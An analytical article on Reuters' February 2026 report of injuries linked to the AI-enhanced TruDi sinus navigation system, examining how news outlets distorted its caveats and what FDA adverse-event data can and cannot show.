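# Reaction to Reuters' February 2026 report on AI injuries in operating rooms

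## What Reuters reported in February 2026 and what the TruDi system does

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where the tip of an instrument is inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then a unit of the healthcare company Johnson & Johnson, launched it in the United States in 2018 and added artificial intelligence (AI) to its software in 2021. TruDi is the main case in Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a long investigation of AI in medicine published on 9 February. The news agency reviewed safety records at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. It found eight reports of problems with TruDi from the years before the AI was added and at least 100 from the years since. Reuters did not claim to know whether the AI contributed to the difference.

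### The operation and where it can go wrong

Chronic sinusitis is a lasting inflammation of the sinuses, the air-filled hollows in the bones around the nose and eyes. It causes a blocked nose, facial pain or pressure, and a dulled sense of smell. In its 2021 announcement of the AI features, published by Surgical Robotics Technology as *Acclarent Launches First AI-Powered ENT Navigation Technology* (ENT stands for ear, nose and throat), Acclarent said doctors diagnose some form of sinusitis in more than 30 million American adults a year. The company also said that medicine, the usual first treatment for the chronic form, does too little for at least a fifth of patients, who may then need surgery.

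Balloon sinuplasty is a relatively gentle operation. The surgeon passes a small balloon through the nostril into the opening of a blocked sinus and inflates it. This widens the opening, so the sinus drains better and the inflammation eases.

Sinus surgery is delicate because the sinuses border the eye sockets, and only thin bone at the base of the skull separates some of them from the brain and the fluid around it. If an instrument goes through that bone, cerebrospinal fluid can leak out through the nose. The deepest sinus, the sphenoid, lies beside the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain, and injuring one of these arteries can cause a stroke. Moving an instrument a few millimetres can take it from a safe position to a dangerous one, and a surgeon with a camera in the nostril can see the lining of the passage ahead but not what lies behind the bone.

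### How the device finds the instrument

Image-guided navigation is meant to supply the missing view. Like satellite navigation in a car, it has to put a moving dot in the right place on a map made beforehand. The map is a scan of the patient's head from before the operation, usually a CT scan, and the dot is the tip of the instrument.

TruDi uses magnetism to place the dot. The consultancy Innolitics republishes the papers on which the FDA cleared the system's third version in 2023. The papers describe an emitter pad that generates a weak magnetic field, which induces a current in a tiny sensor at the instrument's tip. The system uses that current to calculate the tip's position ten times a second. A tracker on the patient's forehead lets it correct for head movements.

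So far, the system has located the tip only relative to its own equipment. To show the tip on the scan, it also needs registration, which aligns the patient's head with the scan. The surgeon uses a probe to record points on the patient's face, and the software matches them to the same points on the scan. If the match is poor, the icon appears in the wrong place on the screen, and the image may still look normal.

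The makers specify an accuracy of 2 millimetres as a root mean square, a kind of average that gives large errors more weight than small ones. A single reading can therefore be off by more than 2 millimetres while the system still meets its specification. In tests without patients, the third version had a location error of 0.55 millimetres on the bench against a high-precision robot, and 1.2 millimetres in a simulated operation that included the registration step.

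When Acclarent launched the device in 2018, three years before it included AI, the company warned in a safety notice that inaccurate navigation could injure the eye sockets or central nervous system. Hearing Review printed the notice.

### From launch to sale, 2018 to 2024

Acclarent developed TruDi with Biosense Webster, a company whose technology tracks catheters inside the heart. The FDA cleared the system on 10 March 2018, under the earlier name used in Innolitics' *Acclarent ENT Navigation System (K173628)*, and surgeons completed the first cases on 16 April. Like most such devices, it reached the market through 510(k) clearance, for which the maker must show that a new device is as safe and effective as one already legally on sale, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification*. This process usually requires no clinical trial, and TruDi had none. The evidence came from bench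 tests and simulated operations on cadavers.

A second version followed in January 2020, and its clearance extended to surgery at the base of the skull. The papers for that version, also republished by Innolitics, list Biosense Webster's Israeli company as the manufacturer and Acclarent as the distributor. This is now relevant because part of Acclarent's defence in court is that it only distributed the system.

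The AI launched in 2021 as a software package with two features. TruSeg automatically marks anatomical structures on the CT scan, such as the eyes and the brain, and the system alerts the surgeon when a tracked instrument comes near one. TruPath calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon has chosen, without crossing bone. Jeff Hopkins, then Acclarent's president, called the launch "a leap forward".

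TruSeg labels the scan and TruPath draws the route. Magnetic tracking and registration, which TruDi had from the start, determine where the instrument icon appears on the scan. A wrong boundary on the scan could still mislead a surgeon, since the proximity alerts depend on it, but that is a different kind of error from a misplaced instrument icon.

In July 2023 the FDA cleared the third version, which among other changes let users edit the automatic segmentation by hand. In September, Acclarent began recalling systems that ran a particular software version and were used with the TruDi Curette, one of its cutting instruments, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023). In a recall, the manufacturer corrects or removes a device that violates a law the FDA enforces, often by repairing or relabeling it rather than taking it back. This recall was Class II, the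 middle of three levels. According to the FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?*, Class II covers problems that may cause temporary or reversible harm, or that carry a slight chance of serious harm.

Integra LifeSciences (2023), a medical technology company, announced in December that it would buy Acclarent from a Johnson & Johnson company for $275 million in cash, and Integra LifeSciences (2024) reported the purchase complete on 1 April. This is why Johnson & Johnson referred Reuters to Integra when asked about the injuries. The AI launch and both operations that led to lawsuits took place while Johnson & Johnson still owned Acclarent.

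### What kind of AI this is

TruDi, as Reuters described it, contained nothing like the chatbots through which most people have encountered AI since about 2023. ChatGPT and its rivals run on large language models, which developers train on enormous quantities of text and which produce text in reply.

TruDi's software uses machine learning in a narrower sense, meaning a program that learns one task from example data. Developers typically build a program that outlines anatomy by starting with many scans that people have already outlined and adjusting the program until its outlines come close to theirs. The finished program can mark up a new patient's scan, but it cannot converse or give advice. When it fails, it draws an edge in the wrong place or mislabels a structure.

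The FDA authorised its first AI medical devices in 1995, two pattern-matching systems that screened for cervical cancer. Reuters treated chatbots as a separate development from this kind of software, with their own hazards.

### The reports about TruDi

An adverse event report is a notice to the FDA that a device malfunctioned or was in use when a patient was harmed. It does not establish the cause. In roughly TruDi's first three years on the market, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of a patient injury. Since AI was added to the device, the agency has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events combined, so that figure is not a count of injured people. According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

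In most of those 10 or more cases, the system allegedly gave the surgeon the wrong location for an instrument inside the patient's head. Reuters described four injuries. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose. In another case, a surgeon mistakenly punctured the base of the patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery, one following a sinuplasty in June 2022 and the other following one in May 2023. Such injuries would be expected if an instrument strayed a short distance from where the surgeon believed it was, but they are also known risks of operating in this part of the head, with or without computer guidance.

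Reuters called the reports unconfirmed and wrote that the role of AI in the events was unclear. It also relayed the FDA's cautions that the reports often lack detail, that the agency redacts them to protect trade secrets, and that a single incident can generate several of them. In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the guide to its public collection of reports, the FDA states that the data are not intended for evaluating a change in event rates over time. Comparing eight reports before the AI with 100 after it encourages readers to use the data that way. Reuters also did not give the number of TruDi operations in either period, which is needed to turn the two counts into rates.

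Both stroke patients have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Acclarent denies the allegations, and Integra says there is no credible evidence of a causal link. Reuters could not independently verify the plaintiffs' claims, partly because a judge's protective order covers the supporting records.

### The wider count, and two other devices

TruDi was the most alarming case in the investigation but not the only one. At the time, the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,357 entries, double the number it had authorised through 2022. IntuitionLabs puts the list at 1,614 entries as of the September 2026 update. The FDA compiles the list mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the summaries of authorisation documents, so it can miss AI devices whose summaries don't use those terms.

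Reuters matched the list against the FDA's files and found at least 1,401 reports about listed devices between 2021 and October 2025. At least 115 of these, about one in twelve, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. The smaller number is more relevant because a report about a listed device, such as one about a broken cable, may not involve its AI. Even the 115 may include ordinary programming faults unrelated to machine learning. For scale, the FDA receives more than two million device reports a year in total, according to its *MDR Data Files*. Reuters also raised concerns about recalls of AI devices, citing a study, and about the loss of AI specialists at the FDA.

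The investigation also singled out two other devices, neither of which guides surgery. One of them, Samsung Medison's Sonio Detect, analyses fetal ultrasound images. It identifies which view of the fetus an image shows, finds anatomical structures in it and highlights in yellow whatever it could not verify. The person doing the scan can override its output. Somebody complained to the FDA that the software "wrongly labels fetal structures and associates them with the wrong body parts", but did not allege harm to any patient. Samsung Medison replied that the complaint does not indicate a safety issue. The full headline of the Reuters investigation mentions "botched surgeries and misidentified body parts", and the second phrase refers to this ultrasound software, not to an error during surgery.

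Reuters dated the complaint inconsistently, to June 2025 in the body of the article and to June 2022 under a displayed quotation. The later date is almost certainly right, because the clearance letter in Innolitics' *Sonio Detect* is dated 25 July 2023, and a complaint from June 2022 would have preceded the software's first American clearance by more than a year. Some error was to be expected. In tests on 17,885 images reported in the same papers, the original version detected about 86% of the brain structures it should have found and 90% of the heart structures.

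The other device is Medtronic's LINQ series of heart monitors, small implants that track a patient's heart rhythm over long periods. At least 16 reports claimed that monitors in the series had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses, and none mentioned an injury. After the implant records an episode, the data go to Medtronic's network, where AI software discards alerts it classifies as false for pauses and for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm. This is meant to save clinics from reviewing false alarms, but the software can also discard real alerts. According to Medtronic's own figures for one model, it removes 85% of false alerts while keeping 99.9% of true pause alerts and 98.2% of true atrial fibrillation alerts. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 episodes and found only one abnormal rhythm that its device had missed.

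## How news outlets retold the report

The first retellings of the Reuters investigation appeared within a day. On 10 February, Pakistan's Aaj News published a short, mostly careful summary, *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026). The same day, Bennett's *AI surgery tool blamed for injuring patients instead of helping heal them* (2026), on the entertainment site Dexerto, referred to "hundreds of complaints", a number Reuters had not reported for TruDi. On 14 February, Modern Diplomacy published a condensed rewrite, *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026), which changed Reuters' "malfunctions and adverse events" to "malfunctions and injuries".

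These articles and the longer ones that followed contain almost no new information about the device. A dozen articles repeating the figure of 100 reports count as only one piece of evidence about TruDi, because they all took it from Reuters. They are better evidence about the public reaction, since they show what writers concluded, on what grounds, and how quickly a claim's careful wording can be lost in retelling.

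### What the outlets concluded

Technology and general-interest sites were the harshest. The headline of VICE's *AI-Powered Tools in the Operating Room Is Probably a Bad Idea* went further than the article, which called TruDi's record "mixed at best". VICE cited the FDA reports, the two Texas lawsuits, the study of recalls and the complaints about other devices. It ended by noting that regulators must oversee technologies that change faster than the rules. That is a reason to change the rules or slow down, but showing that AI tools in surgery are a bad idea would require comparing their harms with their benefits, and VICE credited TruDi with "a few successes" without naming any.

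Gizmodo's *The Last ‘Person’ You Want Handling Your Surgery Is a Hallucinating Robot* blamed people who trust flawed systems too much. It argued that companies may have rushed products to market and that the FDA, after losing many of its AI specialists, was unlikely to catch the problems. It ended by saying that the old Silicon Valley motto "move fast and break things" should not apply to the human body. De Boer's *AI Enters the Operating Room*, on the product-review site Gadget Review, used the same motto. It said readers were witnessing "beta testing of life-critical software on actual patients", but also acknowledged that AI has real potential in surgery.

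The computer-hardware site Tom's Hardware drew a narrower conclusion in *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket*. It objected to the way device makers bring AI products to market as updates of older ones, which it thought was not thorough enough where health is at stake. Tangermann, writing for the technology news site Futurism, made a similar point about devices reaching the market without clinical trials in *AI-Powered Surgery Tool Repeatedly Injuring Patients, Lawsuits Claim*. Tangermann also described other problems with medical AI, including a stethoscope that raised false alarms about heart failure, chatbots that give wrong medical advice, and doctors who may be losing the ability to spot cancer unaided.

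The Week's *AI surgical tools might be injuring patients* is a digest published after the Futurism and Tom's Hardware articles, both of which it quotes. Unlike most of the other coverage, it described what surgeons might gain from AI. Drawing on Forbes, it explained that smoke and two-dimensional images make keyhole surgery difficult, and that AI tools can give surgeons a clearer view. It ended optimistically, quoting the recall study's suggestion that more clinical testing before sale and better surveillance afterwards may reduce errors. Nobody has shown that those measures would have prevented the TruDi injuries.

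The longest opinion piece appeared on 16 February at Blaze Media (2026), the publisher of the conservative site TheBlaze. In it, the podcast host Daniel Horowitz argued that AI looks competent and then fails when it matters. He wrote that people hand over their judgment to something that passes for an expert and sounds confident even when its information is uncertain. He added that the vast sums invested in AI and the lagging returns create pressure for hasty approval. He concluded that the FDA must not put speed before safety, and that human judgment has to remain the last defence against danger.

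The trade press was calmer. MD+DI, a magazine for the medical device industry, covered the investigation the week it came out, in an article that Patsnap Synapse republished. MD+DI called the reported outcomes "horrific" but concluded that companies should test thoroughly, validate their algorithms and be open about how their devices work. It also listed promising uses of AI, such as detecting strokes early. On 13 February, Paone (2026) wrote in *ICYMI*, a short item for operating-room managers, that negative stories about AI can become "accepted truths" among the public, and that Reuters had spread "some more bad vibes". Paone linked to the full report and did not dispute any of its facts.

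### Where the claims changed

Most of the retellings altered something. The table sets the main changes beside what Reuters reported.

| Outlet | What Reuters reported | What the outlet wrote |
|---|---|---|
| VICE | Johnson & Johnson's Acclarent passed to Integra in 2024 | Integra is "under the Johnson & Johnson umbrella" |
| VICE | The "misidentified body parts" concern ultrasound software | They are part of TruDi's track record |
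| The Week | The FDA received at least 100 reports after TruDi gained AI | The reports are "related to the device's AI" |
| Tangermann, Futurism | A surgeon used TruDi, which includes AI, to confirm where his instruments were | The AI confirms the position |
| Horowitz, TheBlaze | TruDi allegedly misinformed surgeons about instrument location | The software "reportedly hallucinated" |
| Horowitz, TheBlaze | At least 100 reports, with no mention of a record | "A record number of malfunctions" |
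| Horowitz, TheBlaze | At least 10 people injured | Eight serious injuries |
| Gizmodo | FDA reports are not meant to determine causes | The incidents are "still under review" |
| Gizmodo | 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation | 43% of devices had problems that took them off the market within a year |
| de Boer, Gadget Review | Eight reports before the AI and at least 100 after, mixing malfunctions and adverse events | The upgrade "triggered" a 1,250% increase in injury reports |
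| Tom's Hardware | Two lawsuits, both about TruDi | Lawsuits involving three machines |
| Paone, trade brief | The role of AI is unclear | Errors "caused by faulty AI performance" |

Gadget Review reported a 1,250% increase, but the rise from 8 reports to 100 is 1,150%, since the 92 additional reports are 11.5 times the original 8. De Boer probably divided 100 by 8, which gives 12.5. That makes the later total 1,250% of the earlier one, but the increase excludes the original 8 reports.

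Gadget Review's use of the word "injury" is more misleading than its arithmetic. Reuters reported one injury report from before the AI and at least 10 injured people afterwards. Going from 1 to 10 would be a rise of 900%, but even that figure would mean little, because one more injury report in the early years would have cut it to 400%. Gadget Review also claims that the upgrade caused the rise. Further down, the same article says only that the upgrade coincided with a "tenfold" increase, so the worst version is in the key takeaways at the top, where a hurried reader is most likely to see it. Gadget Review discloses that AI assists its editorial process, but there is no evidence that this produced the mistake.

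In several other changes, outlets named the AI where Reuters had named the device. Reuters had written that the TruDi Navigation System allegedly misinformed surgeons. The Week made "the AI" the subject of that sentence and left the rest in quotation marks. Futurism's version may come from a misread clause. Reuters wrote that the surgeon was employing TruDi, "which uses AI, to confirm the position of his instruments", and a reader who misses the second comma will think the AI confirms the position. Magnetic tracking and registration put the instrument on the screen, as they did before 2021. Readers who believe that the AI locates the instrument will take every wrong location for an AI error, but whether the AI had any part in those errors is disputed in the lawsuits.

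Horowitz went further, arguing that anyone who has used a large language model can easily understand how AI could misidentify anatomy. TruDi's software can mislabel anatomy too, but a chatbot's errors are a poor guide to how TruDi fails. Most of the injuries allegedly involved the location of the instrument, not the identity of the anatomy. Gizmodo's headline about a "hallucinating robot" also wrongly likened TruDi to a chatbot, and TruDi is not a robot. The Reuters article does use the word "hallucinations", but for false output that FDA scientists tried to minimise when they reviewed AI devices in general.

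Gizmodo's mistake about recalls gives the most exaggerated picture of the industry. Reuters reported that the researchers linked 60 devices to 182 recalls, and 43% of 182 is about 78 recalls. If 43% of the 1,357 devices on the FDA's list had left the market within a year, that would be more than 580 devices. A recall also does not always take a device off the market. Reuters is partly to blame for the confusion. The 43% describes how soon the recalls came, but Reuters added that this was about twice "the recall rate" of comparable devices, which sounds like a measure of how many devices are recalled at all. Tom's Hardware likewise reported that AI devices have twice the usual recall rate.

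Gizmodo also wrote that few of the 1,357 devices are "free of concern". Reuters had found reports involving dozens of AI devices, so most of the devices on the list had none. Gizmodo described the incidents as "still under review", which implied that an FDA verdict is coming. Reuters mentioned no such review. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told Reuters only that the FDA doesn't discuss possible or ongoing compliance matters.

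VICE's error about ownership could mislead readers about who is now responsible for the device. VICE also wrote that TruDi's AI had been in use for "the past three years", when it had been available for more than four. The article suggested that the FDA approved the device on the promise of machine learning, but the agency first cleared TruDi in 2018, when the device had no machine learning.

### Which caveats survived

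Few outlets dropped all of Reuters' caveats. Tangermann and MD+DI kept the companies' denials and the statements that the FDA reports were unconfirmed and AI's role unclear. Gizmodo quoted Integra's denial at length. Tom's Hardware opened with descriptions of spraying blood and strokes, and warned in its second paragraph that the FDA reports do not establish AI as the root cause. It left out the companies' denials about TruDi, as did The Week and Horowitz's column in TheBlaze. The column did call the reports unconfirmed and acknowledge that causation "is yet to be proven", in the sentence that introduced its list of injuries.

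Some outlets also weakened or distorted the report's caveats. VICE wrote that the companies argue the FDA reports don't prove fault. They do argue that, but Reuters had also made the point in its own voice and attributed a similar one to the FDA. VICE's version makes a limitation that the regulator acknowledges look like a defendant's excuse. Integra had said the reports show only that TruDi was in use during operations where something went wrong. Aaj News garbled this reply, writing that TruDi "was used only during surgeries in which adverse events occurred", which would mean that every operation with the device involved an adverse event.

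*AI Powered Medical Devices Leads to Spike in Surgery Mistakes*, a Freezenet blog post, reproduces Reuters' main disclaimers word for word and correctly tells readers that large language models are not to blame this time. It still treats the causal claim in its headline as established, and adds the story to a running list of AI failures as "one more item to throw onto the evidence pile".

In *AI Good and Bad*, a thread on the security-camera forum IP Cam Talk, one participant compared the original report with *Botched Surgeries And Misidentified Body Parts* (2026), a retelling by the finance site ZeroHedge. The participant called the retelling fraudulent because it left out that the reports were unconfirmed, that Reuters could not confirm the allegations and that the role of AI was unclear. That charge is too strong, because ZeroHedge did report the manufacturers' denials and the regulators'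 warning that such reports cannot prove a device caused an injury. The participant also asked how many patients were harmed when their doctors did not use the AI, since what matters is whether AI increases or reduces the error rate. None of the news articles and columns described above raised that question.

### What the outlets added

Outlets added little original reporting. MD+DI came closest, with its own interview of Maria Palombini, who leads healthcare work at the standards body IEEE. Palombini spoke about AI in medical technology generally, not about TruDi. She thought it "too early to tell" how much AI would improve healthcare and recommended "an extremely large grain of salt". The magazine also cited a February 2025 warning from Scott Whitaker, the head of AdvaMed, which represents device makers. He had said that if the FDA lost its recently hired AI specialists, the remaining reviewers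 would make "slower and potentially inappropriately conservative decisions".

In the consumer press, Gizmodo and Tangermann feared that a depleted FDA would miss dangerous faults, while AdvaMed feared that it would delay good products. Both could happen, since an overworked reviewer without the right expertise can delay one device and overlook a defect in another.

Horowitz and Gizmodo went back to the recall study and reported that publicly traded companies made many of the recalled devices, a finding Reuters had not mentioned. Horowitz quoted the researchers' suggestion that pressure from investors for faster launches might explain this, and their remark that the idea needs further study. Gizmodo said the explanation may apply to Johnson & Johnson.

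The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, is the most restrained retelling. Its editors created it on 28 March to cover the case of Erin Ralph, one of the two stroke patients. They labelled the harm "alleged", recorded the companies' denial and took the date of the operation, 23 June 2022, from a court filing. They also listed TruPath, the route-planning feature, among the allegedly implicated systems, although Reuters had not singled it out. The only news report attached to the entry is the one from Reuters.

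### Different politics, similar conclusions

TheBlaze is a conservative outlet, while Gizmodo and Futurism's Tangermann openly criticized the Trump administration. All three nonetheless concluded that AI devices are reaching patients too fast and that the FDA cannot check them properly, though they differed over whom to blame. TheBlaze's Horowitz blamed an alliance between government and the largest technology companies. The column noted that only 25 scientists remained in the FDA's main unit for assessing AI devices, but did not mention that about 15 had left during the administration's cost-cutting. Those cuts were central to Gizmodo's and Futurism's accounts. Gizmodo added that the cost-cutters, under Elon Musk, had also removed FDA staff who oversaw his brain-implant company, Neuralink.

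The writers' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share a source and each already had a complaint about AI that the story could illustrate. Still, much of what they argued does not depend on their mistakes. Horowitz could make the case for caution from Reuters' reporting on the FDA alone, without the hallucinations or the record number. Reuters reported that the number of authorised AI devices doubled in about three years, that most need no testing on patients, and that the agency's specialist unit shrank. The claim that commercial pressure sped things up is weaker, since for TruDi it is still an allegation in a lawsuit.

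Leaving chatbots aside, Horowitz's point about machines that never show doubt also holds. A surgeon who trusts the screen may get no warning that the registration is poor. Gizmodo's complaint about excessive trust applies here too. But TruDi posed this danger before it had AI, so the danger supports scepticism about navigation displays in general rather than a verdict on machine learning.

At Gadget Review, de Boer compared the checking of AI devices to a fox guarding a henhouse, saying that companies test their own AI for hallucinations and worsening performance. Reuters, however, described FDA scientists doing that testing. The comparison is still partly fair, because the device-regulation expert Alexander Everhart told Reuters that the system relies on manufacturers "to do a good job". VICE's remark that the rules lag behind the technology is close to Everhart's opinion.

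Judging by the table, Paone's worry about accepted truths also has some basis, though Paone's own summary is one of the examples. Some reader comments under the Tom's Hardware article are examples too. One commenter seemed to think that TruDi was a remote-controlled surgical robot whose human operator had been replaced by AI. Another took the "80% accuracy" in one of the lawsuits to mean that the device failed one patient in five, but the suit alleges only that Acclarent set this as a goal for some of the new technology. Others argued about whether a fully staffed FDA would have stopped the device. These comments are too few to represent public opinion, but they show what some readers took away from an article that put its main caveat near the top.

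These outlets were not hostile to every use of AI in surgery. In August 2026 Futurism covered an operation at a London hospital in which AI marked nerves and blood vessels on live video while surgeons removed a tumour from a man's pituitary gland, which lies beside the optic nerves and the arteries that supply the brain. The patient kept his sight. *Doctors Just Used AI to Perform Brain Surgery* (Landymore, 2026) called the operation "an incredible achievement" but asked what happens if the technology goes wrong. This headline also overstated the AI's role, since the surgeons remained in control. A single operation, whether it goes well or badly, does not show how often such tools help or harm patients.

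## What the injury reports can show, and how the device makers answered

Reuters took its TruDi figures from MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports. The device makers replied mainly that such reports prove little. Whether that is fair depends on who files the reports, what goes into them and which events never reach the database.

### How a report reaches the database

More than 95% of reports come from the device's own manufacturer, according to Regulatory Focus, a news service for regulatory specialists. Under the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a manufacturer has 30 days to report after learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would likely cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. The deadline is five working days for events that need urgent action.

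A TruDi report might begin when a surgeon notices that the screen shows a suction tube in the wrong place and tells the company's sales representative. The company must record this as a complaint and decide whether it is serious enough to report. The FDA defines a complaint as any written, electronic or spoken allegation that a device falls short in quality, reliability, safety or performance.

Hospitals have lighter reporting duties. They must report a suspected device-related death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but a serious injury normally only to the manufacturer, and they don't have to report malfunctions. Doctors' offices are exempt from all these duties. The exemption matters for TruDi because Acclarent launched it for use in surgeons' offices as well as operating rooms, as Hearing Review reported. If something goes wrong in an office and the surgeon doesn't tell the company,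 it may never appear in MAUDE. Doctors and patients can report directly to the FDA, but they aren't required to.

A MAUDE entry typically includes a description of the event, codes for the device problem and the effect on the patient, several dates, and whether the manufacturer examined the device. The manufacturer can add its own findings. The FDA replaces trade secrets with "(b)(4)" and private personal or medical information with "(b)(6)", but usually leaves in the patient's age and sex.

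The FDA lists no report field for whether an AI feature was running, so Reuters' later count covers every kind of TruDi problem, not just those involving the AI. Reuters summarised the TruDi reports without quoting any of them, so readers cannot tell how many of the people who filed them suspected the software.

The FDA adds follow-up reports to the original entry, so they do not inflate the total. Duplicates can arise when two parties report the same event. If an imported device may have caused a serious injury, for instance, the importer must notify both the FDA and the manufacturer, and the manufacturer must then file its own report. This could apply to TruDi, since an Israeli company made at least one version of it. One entry can also cover many events, because since 2018 the FDA has allowed some manufacturers to bundle malfunctions into quarterly summaries.

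### Why many events are missing or late

An older FDA programme let manufacturers report incidents in bundles, using spreadsheets that never appeared in the public database. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* found that more than a million reports from about 15 years remained in a database only the FDA could open. Companies reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions through the programme in 2017 alone. The FDA ended it in 2019.

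In November 2026, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists covered a study in the medical journal *The BMJ*. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, reported that the FDA had kept allowing summary reports through exemptions it never made public. The researchers found that 57% of these reports described an adverse event without identifying any problem with the device or its use. In 38%, the company had entered "insufficient information" as the device problem. They also found that 11% were wrongly marked as covering a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

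Kenner's article does not link TruDi's makers to these exemptions, and bundling seems to be rare for similar equipment. For 2022, the FDA lists 1,929 reports covering 1,966 events for navigation devices used in brain surgery, a difference of about 2%.

Undercounting distorts a before-and-after comparison only if the share of events that companies report changes. If they reported half of all TruDi events both before 2021 and afterwards, both totals would be too low but the ratio between them would be right. If that share fell over the years, the real increase was larger than the one Reuters found, and if it rose, the real increase was smaller.

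Late reporting is another problem. An earlier *BMJ* study, led by Alexander Everhart, the device-regulation expert whom Reuters interviewed, examined about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Companies filed 71% of them on time and 9.1% more than 180 days after learning of the event, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the number of late reports as over 1.2 million. That figure appears to include the 15.5% of reports with missing or invalid dates. Excluding those leaves about 600,000 that were demonstrably late.

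Reuters appears, from its wording, to have sorted the TruDi reports by when the FDA received them. If so, a late report about an operation in early 2021, before the AI was added, would have been counted in the AI period. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports in Everhart's study, so late reporting may not have affected the TruDi count much, but a researcher could check using the dates in MAUDE.

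### What else could have raised TruDi's count

TruDi gained new instruments as well as AI during these years. The FDA cleared its suction instruments in July 2018, a probe in March 2020 and the curette in August 2020, according to Innolitics. An error in calibrating any of these can make the screen show its tip in the wrong place. Surgeons had the probe and curette throughout the later period but only for the last part of the early one.

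Recalls can also prompt reports. In November 2021, weeks after it publicised the AI, Acclarent began recalling 1,543 badly calibrated suction instruments, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022* (2021). A surgeon who has just read such a notice is more likely to blame the device for an odd reading than to ignore it. According to the FDA, when Acclarent recalled TruDi software in September 2023, it asked customers to report any problems by phone. Recalls had also occurred before the AI period, and RecallCheck lists one of TruDi suction instruments from March 2019.

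Lawsuits can also add to the number of reports. A suit that blames a device fits the FDA's definition of a complaint, so the manufacturer has to consider whether to report it, even if nobody told the company about the operation at the time. The publicity since February 2026 may raise future counts too.

Report counts also swing widely for whole classes of devices. In the brain-surgery class, reports fell from 3,480 in 2020 to 1,929 in 2022, then rose to 3,755 in 2024. For surgical nerve stimulators, which help surgeons locate nerves, the FDA counted 197 reports in 2021 and 1,156 in 2025, nearly a sixfold rise. Real faults may have caused some of these changes, so the swings are no reason to dismiss TruDi's increase, but they do make it harder to attribute a steep rise to one particular cause.

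### How much could growing use explain?

The most obvious alternative explanation is that surgeons used TruDi more. Reports rose from about 2.7 a year (eight in about three years) to about 25 a year (100 in about four years). If the chance of a report per operation had stayed the same, yearly use would have had to grow about ninefold to explain that rise.

The injuries, one before the AI and at least 10 after it, can be tested separately. Suppose that yearly use, the risk per operation and the share of injuries reported all stayed the same, and that the injuries were independent of one another. Each of the 11 then had a 3 in 7 chance of falling in the three early years rather than the four later ones. The chance that no more than one did so is

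(4/7)¹¹ + 11 × (3/7) × (4/7)¹⁰ ≈ 0.02,

or about 2%. That looks like good evidence that something changed, but the something could be the number of operations. If yearly use merely doubled, the later period contained eight units of use against three, and the chance rises to about 15%.

Use probably grew, if only because it started from zero. The first operations took place at two facilities. The early period also includes the spring of 2020, when American hospitals postponed many non-urgent operations. If use had grown from zero by the same amount every year, the yearly average would have been 3.3 times as high in the later period as in the earlier one.

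| Yearly use in the later period compared with the earlier one | Chance of an injury split at least this uneven | Rise in reports per operation still to be explained |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2% | 9.4 times |
| Doubled | 15% | 4.7 times |
| Steady growth from zero (3.3 times) | 37% | 2.8 times |
| Ninefold (9.4 times) | 81% | None |

If the number of operations grew steadily from zero, the injury figures would be unremarkable, but reports per operation would still have nearly tripled. New instruments, recalls, a change in reporting habits, ordinary faults or the AI could each explain part of that increase, but the reports alone aren't enough to determine how much.

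Even the 2% in the first row makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because Reuters chose TruDi as the most alarming case among dozens of AI devices. About one in 50 devices whose risk had not changed should show a split this uneven by chance. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because the same surgeon performed both operations that led to the Texas lawsuits.

There are few public figures on how much TruDi is used. The software recall of September 2023 covered 141 systems in 29 states and the District of Columbia. It applied only to particular versions of the software, so more systems may have been in use, and there is no comparable figure from before the AI was added. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Integra LifeSciences attributed part of a 2.2% rise in its ear, nose and throat sales to TruDi's disposable instruments. This suggests that surgeons were still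 using the system more, but one quarter's growth across several products is weak evidence of how use has changed since 2018.

Comparing TruDi's numbers with those of its rivals also puts them in context. The FDA's *TPLC*, a summary page for the same class of device, lists navigation systems from Medtronic, Stryker and Brainlab, among others. Beudamed's *Post-Market Surveillance*, an online tool that uses FDA data, counts 420 reports for the whole class between July 2024 and June 2026 and 414 in the two years before. TruDi's 100 or so reports over roughly the same four years would be about 12% of the total. The class had 35 injury reports, and TruDi's 10 injured people would be equivalent to 29% of those.

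The gap is suggestive, but the periods do not match exactly, one figure counts people while the other counts reports, and nobody has published TruDi's share of navigated operations. If TruDi handled a quarter of them, its injury figure would be ordinary and its total number of reports low. The FDA also warns against using MAUDE to compare rates between devices. The comparison does show that hundreds of reports about this kind of equipment are normal, and that almost all concern malfunctions. Only 16 of the latest 420 involved an injury or a death.

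### What Medtronic, Samsung Medison and Johnson & Johnson answered

Medtronic gave the most specific reply. It told Reuters that its heart monitors had missed one abnormal rhythm across the 16 reported episodes and that none of the episodes harmed a patient. The company attributed some episodes to problems with the display of data, and it had told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some. It declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case.

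None of the reports mentions an injury, which is consistent with the claim that no patients were harmed. The rest of Medtronic's account depends on its own review, which outsiders cannot check. A failure in the data display could still cause a clinic to miss an abnormal rhythm, even if the AI was working correctly.

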